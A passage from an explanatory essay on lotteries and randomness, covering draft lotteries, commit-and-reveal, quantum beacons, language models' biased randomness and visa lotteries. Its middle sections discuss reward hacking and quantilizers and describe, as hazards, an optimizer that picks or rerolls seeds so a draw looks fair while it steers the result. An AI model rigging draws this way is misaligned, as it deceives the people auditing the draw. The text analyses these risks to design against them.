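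This history suggests that people tolerate chance in their most personal choices only while they share a belief about what the chance means. Even when they shared such a belief, the Moravians never used chance to find anyone a spouse. The history doesn't show that the marriages were bad.

### Random roommates

In 2018, Duke University stopped letting incoming students choose their first-year roommates and went back to assigning them at random. Nearly half of the previous class had chosen their own, often after meeting on social media, and administrators worried that students were picking people much like themselves.

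Like grant lotteries, assigning roommates at random also helps researchers. It lets them measure how roommates affect each other, which is hard to do when roommates choose each other, because they may have been alike from the start.

*Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) found that first-year roommates at Dartmouth College influenced each other's grades and that peers in the dormitory influenced decisions to join fraternities. Neither roommates nor dormitory peers had a noticeable effect on choice of major. *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use among College Students* (Kremer and Levy, 2008) found that men whose assigned roommate had been drinking before college earned grades about a quarter of a point lower, on a four-point scale, than other men.

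Studies of roommates from different ethnic groups give mostly encouraging results. Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues (2006), in *Empathy or Antipathy?*, surveyed white students at a large state university some years after they were randomly assigned roommates. Those given Black roommates were more likely to support affirmative action and said they felt more comfortable with members of minority groups, though the researchers warned that their samples were small. Shook and Fazio (2008), in *Interracial Roommate Relationships*, found that white students with Black roommates became less anxious about other groups and showed less automatic prejudice. But they also liked their roommates less and spent less time with them than white students with white roommates did. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Van Laar, Levin and colleagues (2005) found that living with someone from another group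 generally reduced prejudice, but that living with Asian American roommates tended to increase it.

These studies compare students who got different roommates by chance, without testing whether the same roommate would have had a different effect if a dean had picked him. The benefits therefore seem to come from contact with someone unfamiliar, which a dean could deliberately arrange more often. If one student in ten belongs to a minority, a random draw gives a majority student a minority roommate only about 10% of the time.

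Assigning roommates at random plausibly still has an advantage over having a dean match them, though these experiments didn't test it. A student whom the university deliberately matches with someone different may suspect that it wants to improve him, and his roommate may feel used for that purpose. If the match is random, neither has reason to think the university intended anything by it.

### Clarke's Jester and Uniques

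Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) instead uses disturbance to protect a society against its own designers. A Central Computer has maintained the city of Diaspar for a billion years. It stores the patterns of citizens' minds and bodies and brings each citizen back at long intervals for another life of about a thousand years. The inhabitants are safe and comfortable, and the thought of going outside terrifies them.

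The designers expected such a stable city to stagnate, so they added two disturbances. One is the Jester, a citizen officially permitted to play pranks and upset routines. The other is the Unique, a rare kind of person who has never lived before. Alvin, the hero, is a Unique and lacks the usual fear. He finds a way out of the city and discovers another community, whose people grow old and raise children.

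The Jester's pranks relieve monotony, but the Uniques address a deeper problem, which is that a system that corrects every departure from its plan can't detect that the plan is wrong. Diaspar's founders built its isolation into the machines and the citizens. Better forecasts wouldn't have helped, because everyone who might have asked about the outside was too afraid to.

The Jester chooses his pranks, and the designers planned for Uniques from the start, so neither device is a lottery. From the citizens' point of view, however, nobody chose or could foresee what Alvin would do. A random draw would have worked less well here because it can only return what is already in the pool. The computer could have shuffled its stored citizens forever without producing anyone willing to leave.

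Daston cites the biologist François Jacob, who described sexual reproduction as one of the main drivers of evolution because every child is a new combination of genes. This variety also protects a species, since a single virus is less likely to kill everyone. Daston doubts that human planners would create as much variety. Judging by cosmetic surgery, she expects that people who could choose genes would make one another more alike.

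Clarke could make Alvin's journey turn out well because he was writing the story. A real Unique might wreck a city that had been working perfectly. Even in the novel, the Jester is so frightened by what he helped start that he escapes into the computer's memory to wait for a later age. A designer who wants this kind of correction should probably let newcomers explore and argue freely, but make it hard for any one of them to do irreversible damage.

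### Drawing lots inside the planner

An optimizer that judges its choices only by their results does worse by drawing lots than by choosing the option it rates highest, provided that its ratings are right. If the ratings may be wrong, it can have a reason to randomize.

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, explains how a very thorough search can go wrong. In its thought experiment, a machine searches all possible future worlds for the one that most impresses human inspectors. Any inspection is much simpler than a whole world, so it can miss a great deal. The top result will be what Armstrong calls a "marketing world", which is ideally suited to impressing inspectors and may be terrible in other respects. A truly good world will usually rank lower because its inhabitants don't spend their time proving to an observer that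 they are happy.

Armstrong suggests choosing at random among all the worlds that inspectors judge acceptable. Marketing worlds need very particular features, so ordinary acceptable worlds should greatly outnumber them. He also considers searching fewer worlds. A random sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain no marketing world but probably no good one either, and he guesses that finding a good one would take a sample of at least a trillion. A compromise is to compare only the futures that follow from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give about 33 million futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them.

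The "quantilizer" turns this idea into a rule with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined it in *Quantilizers* (2016). The planner starts with a list of plans, each with the probability that a safe but unambitious chooser would pick it. It rates the plans, keeps the best-rated fraction q, and draws one of those at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

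Suppose there are 1,000 plans, equally likely at the start, and q is 0.1. The planner keeps the best 100 and gives each a 1% chance. Under blind choice each plan had a chance of 0.1%, so no plan has become more than ten times likelier. Now suppose that one plan is secretly disastrous and that the faulty ratings put it first:

| Method | Plans in the draw | Chance of the disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|
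| Blind choice | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| Taking the best-rated plan | 1 | 100% |

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to pick any given plan as blind choice would be. The same limit applies to expected harm, so if blind choice would do $1,000 of damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do at most $10,000 on average. This holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other rule with an equally strong guarantee achieves a higher average rating.

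Armstrong's draw among acceptable worlds is a threshold lottery and does not limit the chance of picking a trick plan. If only five plans pass the threshold and one of them is a trick, the draw has a 20% chance of picking it. The quantilizer avoids this by drawing from a fixed share of plans instead of from every plan that meets a fixed standard.

But the guarantee is useful only if few plans on the starting list are disastrous. If 200 of the 1,000 plans are disastrous, picking one at random fails 20% of the time, and a limit of ten times that rate, or 200%, gives no protection. Taylor therefore suggests starting from the kinds of action that people would take, on the assumption that these are rarely catastrophic.

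#### Why this doesn't preserve the unbidden

A quantilizer would draw a plan at random from the best-rated tenth. It would have no reason to draw if the ratings were perfect. Citizens would receive the plan and might never know that it had been drawn at random.

Suppose two deans have software for matching roommates. One suspects that the software overrates certain matches, so she chooses at random from its best tenth. She would stop if somebody fixed the program. The other trusts the software completely but still draws at random from the whole class, because she wants students to live with someone whom nobody picked for them. If the program improved, she would keep doing this, even though she would be giving up better matches.

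#### What later work found

Several studies have tested randomization as a safeguard against faulty ratings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses AI agents that receive a false reward signal in some situations. An agent that maximizes the signal may seek out a situation where it is falsely high. If such situations are rare, the agent loses much less by picking at random among many high-reward situations.

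Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. Quantilizers did better than the alternatives he compared them with, including agents that maximized the score. His analysis shows that the method gives the best guarantee if the demonstrations it starts from are reasonably good and the score makes plans look better than they are. If the score makes plans look worse, either copying the demonstrations or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee.

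Best-of-n sampling, a common technique with language models, has a similar limit. The model writes n answers and a second program picks the one it rates highest. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. Best of ten therefore has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) picked answers with one rating program and checked them with a larger one that stood in for people's true preferences. As they picked from more answers, the larger program's score at first rose, and with weaker rating programs it later fell. The best amount of selection depended on how good the ratings were, which a planner usually doesn't know in advance.

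The guarantee also weakens when a planner makes many choices in sequence. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times more likely than under blind choice. Drawing once among complete ten-step plans keeps the limit at ten times, but then the planner can't adjust to what happens along the way.

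## Making a draw that no one can foresee or steer

A draw needs known chances, a result that nobody can foresee or influence, and a record that outsiders can check. A draw can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If a name slip sticks to the side of the hat, nobody can predict the winner, but the chances aren't what the organisers think. If a computer makes a fair draw on Monday and the operator tells his cousin the result before it is announced on Friday, the cousin can profit from knowing it early.

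An official who holds a draw in secret can also repeat it until he gets the result he wants. Suppose he has a friend among 20 candidates. He runs an honest lottery program up to 20 times and stops as soon as the friend wins. The friend's chance rises from 5% to about 64%, even though each run is fair. The Athenians drew jurors in front of the men hoping to serve, which made this hard to do.

### The 1969 draft lottery

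In the 1960s, local boards decided which young Americans had to fight in Vietnam. They drafted poor men and Black men at higher rates than others, as Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2020) recount in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*. President Nixon wanted a fairer method. On 1 December 1969, on live television, officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl, each containing one date of the year. The first date drawn was 14 September, so men born that day got number 1, and the military called low numbers first. It eventually called men with numbers up to 195, according to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*.

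Within weeks, statisticians noticed that men born late in the year had done badly. In a fair draw, the expected average for every month is 183.5. The actual averages were:

| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
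| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

Even a fair draw gives some months better numbers than others, so the averages alone don't prove a fault. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, describes a simple test. Of the 183 dates in the first half of the draw, 74 were from the first half of the year and 109 from the second. A fair draw would produce a split that uneven less than once in 2,000 draws.

The cause was probably the packing, which Fienberg (1971) describes in *Randomization and Social Affairs*. Two officials put the January capsules in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the February capsules into the empty side, scraped them in with the January ones, and did the same for each later month. This mixed the January capsules with others 11 times and the December capsules only once. One of the officials shook the box and carried it up three flights of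 stairs. Later somebody carried it back down and poured the capsules into the bowl, where nobody stirred them. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

The captain in charge couldn't remember which end of the box he had poured from, so most people could not have known beforehand whether the bias would hurt men born early or late in the year. Someone who had filmed the packing and pouring could have made a good guess.

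The same agency had made a similar mistake in 1940, when it poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought too short. Fienberg reports that none of the first 2,400 draws produced a number between 300 and 600.

After the 1969 draw, Senator Edward Kennedy asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and its president passed the request to John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton. Tukey recruited five other prominent statisticians and drafted testimony for a Senate hearing, which he apparently never delivered. He argued that people can't tell from one result whether a draw was random, so they have to understand the process that produced it.

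Since any device may have a hidden fault, Tukey recommended combining several. If two people each toss a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match, both results are equally likely as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads.

The officials who ran the next lottery, in July 1970, followed much of this advice. They drew each date from one rotating cylinder and its number from another. They loaded the capsules in an order taken from National Bureau of Standards random tables, as a Chicago graduate student, Jonathan Still, had also suggested. Tukey had them practise with black and white capsules to see how long the mixing took. They decided to turn the cylinders for an hour before the draw and several times between picks. This time, 94 of the 182 lowest numbers went to dates in the first half of the year and 88 to dates in the second, and Starr found no evidence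 of bias.

### The golden urn

The draft officials made an honest mistake. In Tibet, people have argued for more than two centuries about who should control a draw.

Tibetan Buddhists believe that certain lamas, including the Dalai Lama and the Panchen Lama, are reborn as children whom monks must find. In the 1790s, the Qianlong emperor of China's Qing dynasty suspected that noble families were steering these searches towards their own relatives. He sent a golden urn to Lhasa and ordered officials to draw the child's name from it, with his representatives present. The urn could stop a noble family from choosing the child, but it also gave the emperor a role in the selection. Tibetans recognised the ninth, thirteenth and fourteenth Dalai Lamas without using the urn.

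The dispute resumed in 1995, when the Dalai Lama named a six-year-old boy, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, as the new Panchen Lama. The Chinese authorities rejected the choice and took the boy away, and he hasn't appeared in public since. They then held an urn draw among three other boys. Arjia Rinpoche, an abbot who attended and later fled to the United States, says an official told him that the organisers had put cotton under one of the lots to make it stand higher than the others.

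Even if this story is false, the authorities controlled the list of names. When one side chooses all three names, even a perfectly random draw only settles which of its candidates wins. In 2025 the Dalai Lama said that his own foundation would have sole authority to recognise his successor, and the Chinese government replied that the urn and its own approval were still required. Better mixing wouldn't resolve this dispute, because it is about who has the authority to choose.

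### Physical, pseudorandom and quantum sources

Coins, dice and drums of capsules are physical sources of randomness. They obey ordinary mechanics, but tiny differences in a throw change the result, and spectators can't measure those differences in time to predict it. Observers with better instruments sometimes can, as gamblers showed when they beat roulette wheels by timing the ball with hidden computers. A society full of cameras and fast predictors should therefore close the list of candidates and bar changes to the stakes before the coin leaves the hand.

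A pseudorandom source is a calculation that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. Real generators use far more complicated rules, but the same seed still produces the same sequence. This makes them easy to audit, but anyone who knows the seed and the method can work out the result.

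Suppose an optimizer runs a pseudorandom draw among three candidates whom it rates 6, 7 and 9. If it can choose the seed, it can try several until the candidate rated 9 wins, and the published draw will pass every check. If somebody else chooses the seed but the optimizer can see it, the optimizer can still ask for a new one whenever the candidate rated 6 would win. That candidate then has no chance, even though nobody has tampered with the generator.

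If an optimizer knows who will win a draw and could stop it, letting the draw go ahead means accepting that winner. Even if the optimizer promises never to interfere, outsiders who see a draw go ahead can't tell whether it kept its promise or liked the result. It is safer to keep the random seed from the optimizer until the result is binding.

Quantum sources use events such as the measurement of a single photon. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines the outcomes of some of these measurements in advance, so better sensors wouldn't help anyone predict them. But a buyer can't tell by looking at the digits from a "quantum" box whether the box measured anything or read them from a stored list.

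### Sealing numbers and combining them

People who don't trust each other can use a method called commit-and-reveal to make a fair draw. Suppose a union, an employer and a judge must choose one of ten candidates, numbered 0 to 9. Each party secretly writes down a number from 0 to 9 and seals it in an envelope. When all three envelopes are on the table, they open them, add the numbers and keep the last digit. If the numbers are 4, 9 and 2, the total is 15 and candidate 5 is chosen.

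If the employer and the judge conspire, they can fix the sum of their own numbers at 11. The result still depends on the union's number. If it is 0, candidate 1 wins; if it is 1, candidate 2 wins; and so on up to 9, which elects candidate 0. Each candidate wins for exactly one of the union's ten numbers, so each has a 10% chance as long as the union picks at random and keeps its number secret. Tukey's matching coins work for the same reason. Johnson and colleagues note that in 1955 he had also suggested that several people each name a number and add them up to decide where to start reading a table of random digits.

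The envelopes are essential. If the judge could speak last, after hearing 4 and 9, she could elect candidate 8 by saying 5.

Online, a hash function can replace the envelope. It turns any message into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly recover the message from the fingerprint or find another message with the same one. Each party publishes the fingerprint of its number first and the number itself later. Anyone could identify a single digit by computing all ten fingerprints, so each party attaches a long random string to its number before hashing it.

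The last person to open her number can still cheat, because she already knows the result and can refuse to open. If the others then start again, she gets a second try, which raises her favourite's chance from 10% to 19%. Leaving out her number doesn't help, because she can still choose between the result with it and the result without it. A better remedy is to split each sealed number among several trustees who can open it together without her. The method also fails if all the parties conspire, so at least one of them should want something different from the rest. The parties should roll a ten-sided die for their numbers, because a good predictor may be able to guess what someone will think of.

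### Certified randomness and public beacons

Two papers that *Nature* published in 2025 address the problem of the untrusted box.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, got random bits over the internet from a 56-qubit quantum computer, assuming that its owner might cheat. From a random seed of only 32 bits, they generated thousands of small quantum programs whose outputs are partly random. The machine had to return one output per program, which took 2.154 seconds on average. They estimated that Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need about 100 seconds to simulate one program exactly, so a cheat without a quantum computer couldn't have kept up.

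They then used supercomputers to check 1,522 of the 30,010 answers. On a scale where a perfect quantum computer scores about 1 and unrelated digits score about 0, the answers scored 0.32, just above the preset threshold of 0.3. From the speed and the score, they calculated that at least 1,297 of the answers must have come from a real quantum computer. This certified 71,313 bits of randomness, equivalent to that many fair coin tosses, out of nearly 1.7 million bits received.

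That figure depends on what a cheat could do. Liu and colleagues assumed that a cheat would answer each puzzle either honestly or by ordinary simulation, using the best methods they knew and at most four times Frontier's computing power. If the cheat had six times Frontier's power, the same results would certify almost no randomness. They say that these assumptions and the low speed, about one bit per second, rule out immediate practical use. An optimizer that discovered a much faster way to simulate quantum programs could defeat the test without anyone noticing.

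A randomness beacon is a service that keeps publishing random numbers for anyone to use. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) describe one called CURBy in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*. It sends one photon from each linked pair to each of two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station randomly chooses one of two ways to measure its photon and records the result before a signal travelling at the speed of light could reveal the other station's choice.

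A simple game shows why this counts as proof. Two players in separate rooms each hear a random question, 0 or 1, and answer 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, except that when both hear 1 the answers must differ. If they agree on their answers beforehand, they can win in at most three of the four cases, or 75% of the time. Players who measure linked photons can win about 85% of the time. Anyone who sees them beat 75% over many rounds knows that they weren't just reading answers from a list. Real equipment loses some photons, which shrinks the margin, so each run of the beacon uses 15 million trials. In its first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded, and each produced 512 certified bits.

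This certificate doesn't depend on anyone's computing power. It assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that the stations choose their measurements independently of the devices, that the timing and distances are correct, and that the recording equipment is secure and records the results accurately. Someone who wanted to cheat would probably attack that equipment.

CURBy also divides the work so that nobody controls the final number. The National Institute of Standards and Technology measures the photons. Before the measurements begin, the University of Colorado announces how it will analyse the data. The raw results are uneven, so turning them into evenly distributed bits requires a separate random seed, which an independent service releases only after the others have committed to their data. Each party records its steps in a chain of fingerprints that includes fingerprints from the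 others' chains, so the others can notice if it changes its records.

A school with 900 applicants for one place could number them, publish the list, and announce which future beacon number it will use. When that number appears, anyone can divide it by 900 and use the remainder to find the winner. The school has to commit in advance because CURBy published about 186 numbers a day, and a school that could choose among them afterwards could probably favour whomever it liked. For most lotteries, a well-run public drum would be good enough. Certified sources are more useful for important draws in a society where people suspect that some system can predict or tamper with ordinary machines.

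### Asking a language model to pick

A language model can't be relied on to make a fair draw without this equipment. Its software picks each word at random from a list of possibilities, but the model's training determines how likely each possibility is, and asking for a fair choice doesn't make those chances equal.

Language models can often describe a fair coin correctly but still produce biased tosses. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to simulate coins with 101 different biases, making 100 separate tosses of each. One of the models, Llama 3.1, missed the requested frequency by about 20 percentage points on average, and rewording the request changed the error a lot. The error fell to about six points when ordinary software supplied the tosses and the model decided which to accept.

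Newer models have done badly too. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 kinds of random number, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed all 15 tests, and the other passed one. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has 448 tasks, and a perfect random source would pass essentially all of them. GPT-5.4 passed about 15%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, and a far smaller Qwen model about 18%. Letting models reason before answering helped somewhat. These tests cover models released up to the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

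The biases are often easy to learn. Asked for a whole number between -10 and 10, most models in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) favoured 3 and 7, with or without a minus sign. Some models' simulated coin tosses were nearly fair in one language and very biased in another. However, most models generated four-digit PINs almost uniformly. A model's description of its choice as random is also unreliable. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when two models' responses described their answers as random, those answers usually favoured a particular social group.

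An opponent can exploit such habits. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random each time. If every server is equally likely to be inspected, an attacker who picks any one of them succeeds 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers 99.7% of the time, so an attacker who noticed the pattern could succeed in 99.9% of attempts by attacking one of the other two.

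Some of the bias seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, one OLMo model gave the digit 3 a 13% chance before that training, and the assistant version gave it 69%.

Letting a model write and run a program is better, but Gu and colleagues found that the programs kept returning the same "random" number, apparently because the computing environment started every session from the same seed. When they asked the model to invent a seed, the bias returned.

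The models did well when someone gave them a random number. One model received 0.639 and a list of seven colours, multiplied the number by seven to get about 4.5, and correctly took the fifth colour. A model that runs a lottery should therefore get its randomness from an outside source and only apply the published rule. The source should keep its own record of each request, so that neither the model nor its operator can keep requesting numbers until one gives a favourable result.

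### After the draw

None of these precautions protects the result once it is public. Suppose a beacon decides which children go to the better of two schools. Nobody can foresee the list, but once it is out, an optimizer can forecast how each child will do and arrange transfers and tutoring until the children end up roughly where it would have put them without the draw.

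## Keeping the lottery when choosing becomes possible

The optimizer in the school example leaves the draw alone but cancels its effects afterwards. Someone who dislikes a lottery's results can also filter the options beforehand, redraw until a better result comes up, or abolish the lottery. Good predictions make all these moves more tempting, because people can see what they would gain.

Officials can change a lottery's result without overriding it if they are applying a rule announced before the draw. The US diversity visa lottery gives people from countries that have recently sent few immigrants to the US a chance of permanent residence. According to the State Department's *Update on Diversity Visa (DV) Program 2026* (2025), its online system may have mistakenly shown a small number of Cuban entrants as winners. Cubans weren't eligible that year because more than 50,000 of them had immigrated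 in the previous five years, as the department had announced in its instructions before the draw. Removing winners because officials disliked them would have been an override.

### Measuring the chance that remains

We can measure chance in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a draw among n equally likely outcomes carries log₂ n bits, the number of tosses that would be equally uncertain. For 100 outcomes this is about 6.6. Suppose an AI may veto some of the 100 before the draw:

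| Outcomes vetoed | Outcomes left | Bits of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 98 | 2 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

Early vetoes remove less of the lottery's randomness than later ones. Vetoing the first 30 outcomes removes half a bit, about 8% of the total, while vetoing one of the last two removes a whole bit.

Suppose an official instead ranks the 100 outcomes from 1 (worst) to 100 (best), draws twice and keeps the better result. The outcomes are no longer equally likely, so we calculate the entropy by multiplying each outcome's probability p by log₂(1/p) and adding the products, which gives about 6.4 bits. The average rank rises from 50.5 to about 67, slightly above the 65.5 from vetoing the worst 30. But both draws land among the worst 30 in 9% of cases, so redrawing is a poor way to prevent disasters.

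The number of bits in a lottery doesn't measure how much its outcomes matter or which options were removed beforehand. A draw among a thousand nearly identical flats carries about 10 bits, but it matters little which flat anyone gets. An official who vetoes the 30 people he dislikes leaves as many bits as one who vetoes the 30 most dangerous people from the same pool. Anyone checking a lottery should therefore also ask what was removed from it.

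### Safety floors and steering

A safety floor excludes disastrous outcomes and leaves the rest to chance. If a couple has ten embryos and one carries a fatal childhood disease, they can exclude that one and draw among the other nine, which keeps 3.2 of the original 3.3 bits of randomness. Steering means excluding every option except the favourite, which here would be the embryo with the highest score.

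A floor can gradually turn into steering. Suppose officials remove the worst 30% of the remaining options every year. A list of 100 shrinks to 70, then 49, then 34, and after about 13 years only one option remains. This rule always finds something to remove because there is always a worst 30%, whereas a rule against fatal diseases has no effect on a list of healthy embryos.

Even that rule can expand, since people who no longer see fatal diseases may start to think of milder ones as disasters. The designer should list what counts as a disaster before anyone knows the options, and make it harder to add to the list than to shorten it.

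### Yudkowsky's $250

Compensation is harder to judge than a veto because it can look like ordinary help. In *Free to Optimize*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) worries about help so strong that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them. In his example, an AI aims for you to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest.

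On one view, you steered your future almost entirely, since you earned 99.975% of the money. On the other view, you didn't steer it at all, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done no work.

Someone who holds the first view can answer that the AI handed over $250 and left. If you had then stopped working, you would have had only $250. The reply is that the AI had already predicted what you would do. If you had been going to stop, it would have foreseen this and given you $1,000,000 instead. (People reason the same way about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects you to choose.)

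Now suppose a second AI gives you $1,000,000 however much it expects you to earn:

| You earn | Total with the first AI | Total with the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives you far more money, but every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to your total. On the second view, it therefore interferes less than the AI that gave you $250.

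One objection to the second view is that it makes the value of help depend on how the AI reached its decision. A third AI might also give you $1,000,000, but because it wants you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. You would receive the same gift, do the same work and end up with the same sum, yet the second view counts this as serious interference. How the AI decided seems a strange thing to care about, and caring about it would make it difficult for any AI to help.

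Yudkowsky replies that people sometimes care about how they reach a result as well as the result itself. Someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind whether she or an AI finds the cure, but someone who wants to make her own way in life can reasonably mind who arranged her success. He adds that the AI's reasoning affects what it does, since an AI without a target would probably not have given exactly $250.

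A reader's comment under *Free to Optimize* suggests a simpler answer, that the value depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. Unlike the second AI, the third would have given you less if you had been going to earn more. This seems better than relying on the AI's private reasoning, because outsiders can write down a policy and partly test it.

Yudkowsky himself proposes helping people through rules. Nobody prays to gravity, because people know it makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and use it. A powerful AI could similarly improve the rules of the world and then stop interfering. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to plan around. He thinks modern law fails this test, since no one person can know all the regulations.

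### An AI that would have overridden the draw

We can apply the same test to a lottery. Suppose an AI draws evenly among three candidates whom it rates 6, 7 and 9, and would redraw if the lowest-rated one won. The candidate rated 9 wins, so the AI doesn't redraw. The draw still has only one bit of randomness, instead of the 1.6 bits everyone believed, because only two candidates could have won. If the AI would have accepted only the candidate rated 9, the draw has no randomness at all, even though nobody interfered with it.

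Auditors who know the ratings can detect a veto of this kind over many draws, but not from a single one. In 20 fair draws among three candidates, the probability that the lowest-rated one never wins is about 0.03%. For a single important draw, the designer has to make sure the AI can't interfere, which includes keeping it from predicting the random numbers.

The test also distinguishes helping losers from cancelling the draw. Sandel hopes that awareness of luck will make people more willing to share, so it would be odd to forbid all compensation. If every loser gets the same fixed payment, the advantage of winning shrinks only by that amount. But if an AI gives each loser enough to match the winner's forecast, winning makes no difference, and the draw is in effect cancelled.

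### Medical schools in the Netherlands

One losing applicant can put pressure on a lottery, as happened in Dutch medical school admissions. From the 1970s, the Netherlands used a national draw to choose among qualified applicants, and soon gave better odds to those with better school grades. In the 1990s, there was a public outcry after a school-leaver with an average grade of 9.6 out of 10 repeatedly lost the draw.

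Any large lottery will produce such cases. If 1,000 outstanding applicants each have a 70% chance of winning every year, about 27 will lose three years in a row. A designer who announces this in advance can at least say, when it happens, that the system is working as intended.

The Dutch government gave up the lottery in stages. Applicants with an average of 8 or more could skip the draw, and universities could select a growing share of the others. After the lottery ended in 2017, universities had to select students on at least two criteria. Since the 2023–24 academic year, the law has allowed them to use lotteries again.

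The evidence on selection is mixed. *Selection of medical students* (Urlings-Strop, Stijnen and colleagues, 2009) found that selected students in Rotterdam were 2.6 times less likely to drop out than those admitted by lottery. Part of that difference may reflect motivation, since only committed applicants are likely to complete a demanding selection procedure. Mulder, Wouters and colleagues (2022) found in *Selection for health professions education leads to increased inequality of opportunity* that selection also made the student body less diverse, though they didn't think a lottery would solve the problem.

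Ketel, Leuven and colleagues (2016) compared winners and losers of the old draws in *The Returns to Medical School* and estimated that becoming a doctor raised a person's annual earnings by at least 20%. Losers therefore had good reason to attack the lottery, and better selection methods would have strengthened their argument.

### Weighting the H-1B lottery

The United States kept its lottery for H-1B visas but changed the odds. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced even chances with weights that depend on pay. When employers register a worker, they state which of four wage levels the offered salary reaches for that occupation and place. If the registration is selected, they must provide evidence for that level. Hindustan Times' *H-1B lottery changes from October 1* gives the department's estimates of each level's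 chances:

| Wage level | Entries | Estimated chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 1 | 15% |
| II | 2 | 31% |
| III | 3 | 46% |
| IV (highest) | 4 | 61% |

In the last draw under the old rules, officials selected 120,141 of 343,981 eligible registrations, or 35%, according to WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*.

The weights remove little of the lottery's randomness. If one applicant from each level competed for a single visa, an even draw would have 2 bits of uncertainty and the weighted draw 1.85. But the weights would cut the lowest-level applicant's chance of winning from 25% to 10%.

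This weighted lottery differs from Broome's because a high salary may be a sign that a worker will contribute a lot, but it hardly shows that she is owed a visa. The levels are also relative to the occupation, so a newcomer to a high-paying field can get one entry while a veteran in another field gets four with a smaller salary.

The first weighted draw took place in 2026. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that only 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level. The share of selected workers with US advanced degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%. Registrations fell by 38.5% to 211,600, but the weights may not be the main cause. In September 2025 President Trump had introduced a $100,000 payment, mostly for workers applying from abroad. An employer who won't pay it has no reason to enter the draw, so a fee can filter applicants before any weighting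 begins.

Federal courts in Massachusetts and California have since blocked the payment. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) adds that the government has separately proposed a fee of $103,265 for petitions that go through the lottery. If that fee takes effect, it could affect who gets a visa more than the weights do.

Applicants had also found a way to influence the old draw, in which every registration had an equal chance. For fiscal year 2024, 54% of eligible registrations were for people who had more than one, and each extra registration improved their odds. The government then began to draw people instead of registrations. According to WSM Immigration, registrations for people with more than one fell from 408,891 to 47,314 in a year, and to 7,828 the year after.

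### Stopping the diversity visa lottery

Federal law still provides up to 55,000 diversity visas a year, but by December 2026 the government had not opened registration for the 2027 draw. The State Department had announced in November 2025 that changes to the entry process would delay registration (*Changes to Entry Period for 2027 Diversity Visa (DV) Program*, 2025).

In December 2025, a gunman killed two students at Brown University. The suspect, whom authorities also linked to the killing of a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had obtained permanent residence through the diversity visa lottery in 2017. The State Department stopped issuing diversity visas while it reviewed how it checked winners, according to Adhikari Law's *Diversity Visa Issuance Updated Guidance State Department* (2026). Registration was already late before the killings, according to Legal 500's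 *Diversity Visa Lottery 2027* (2026), so they can't explain the whole delay.

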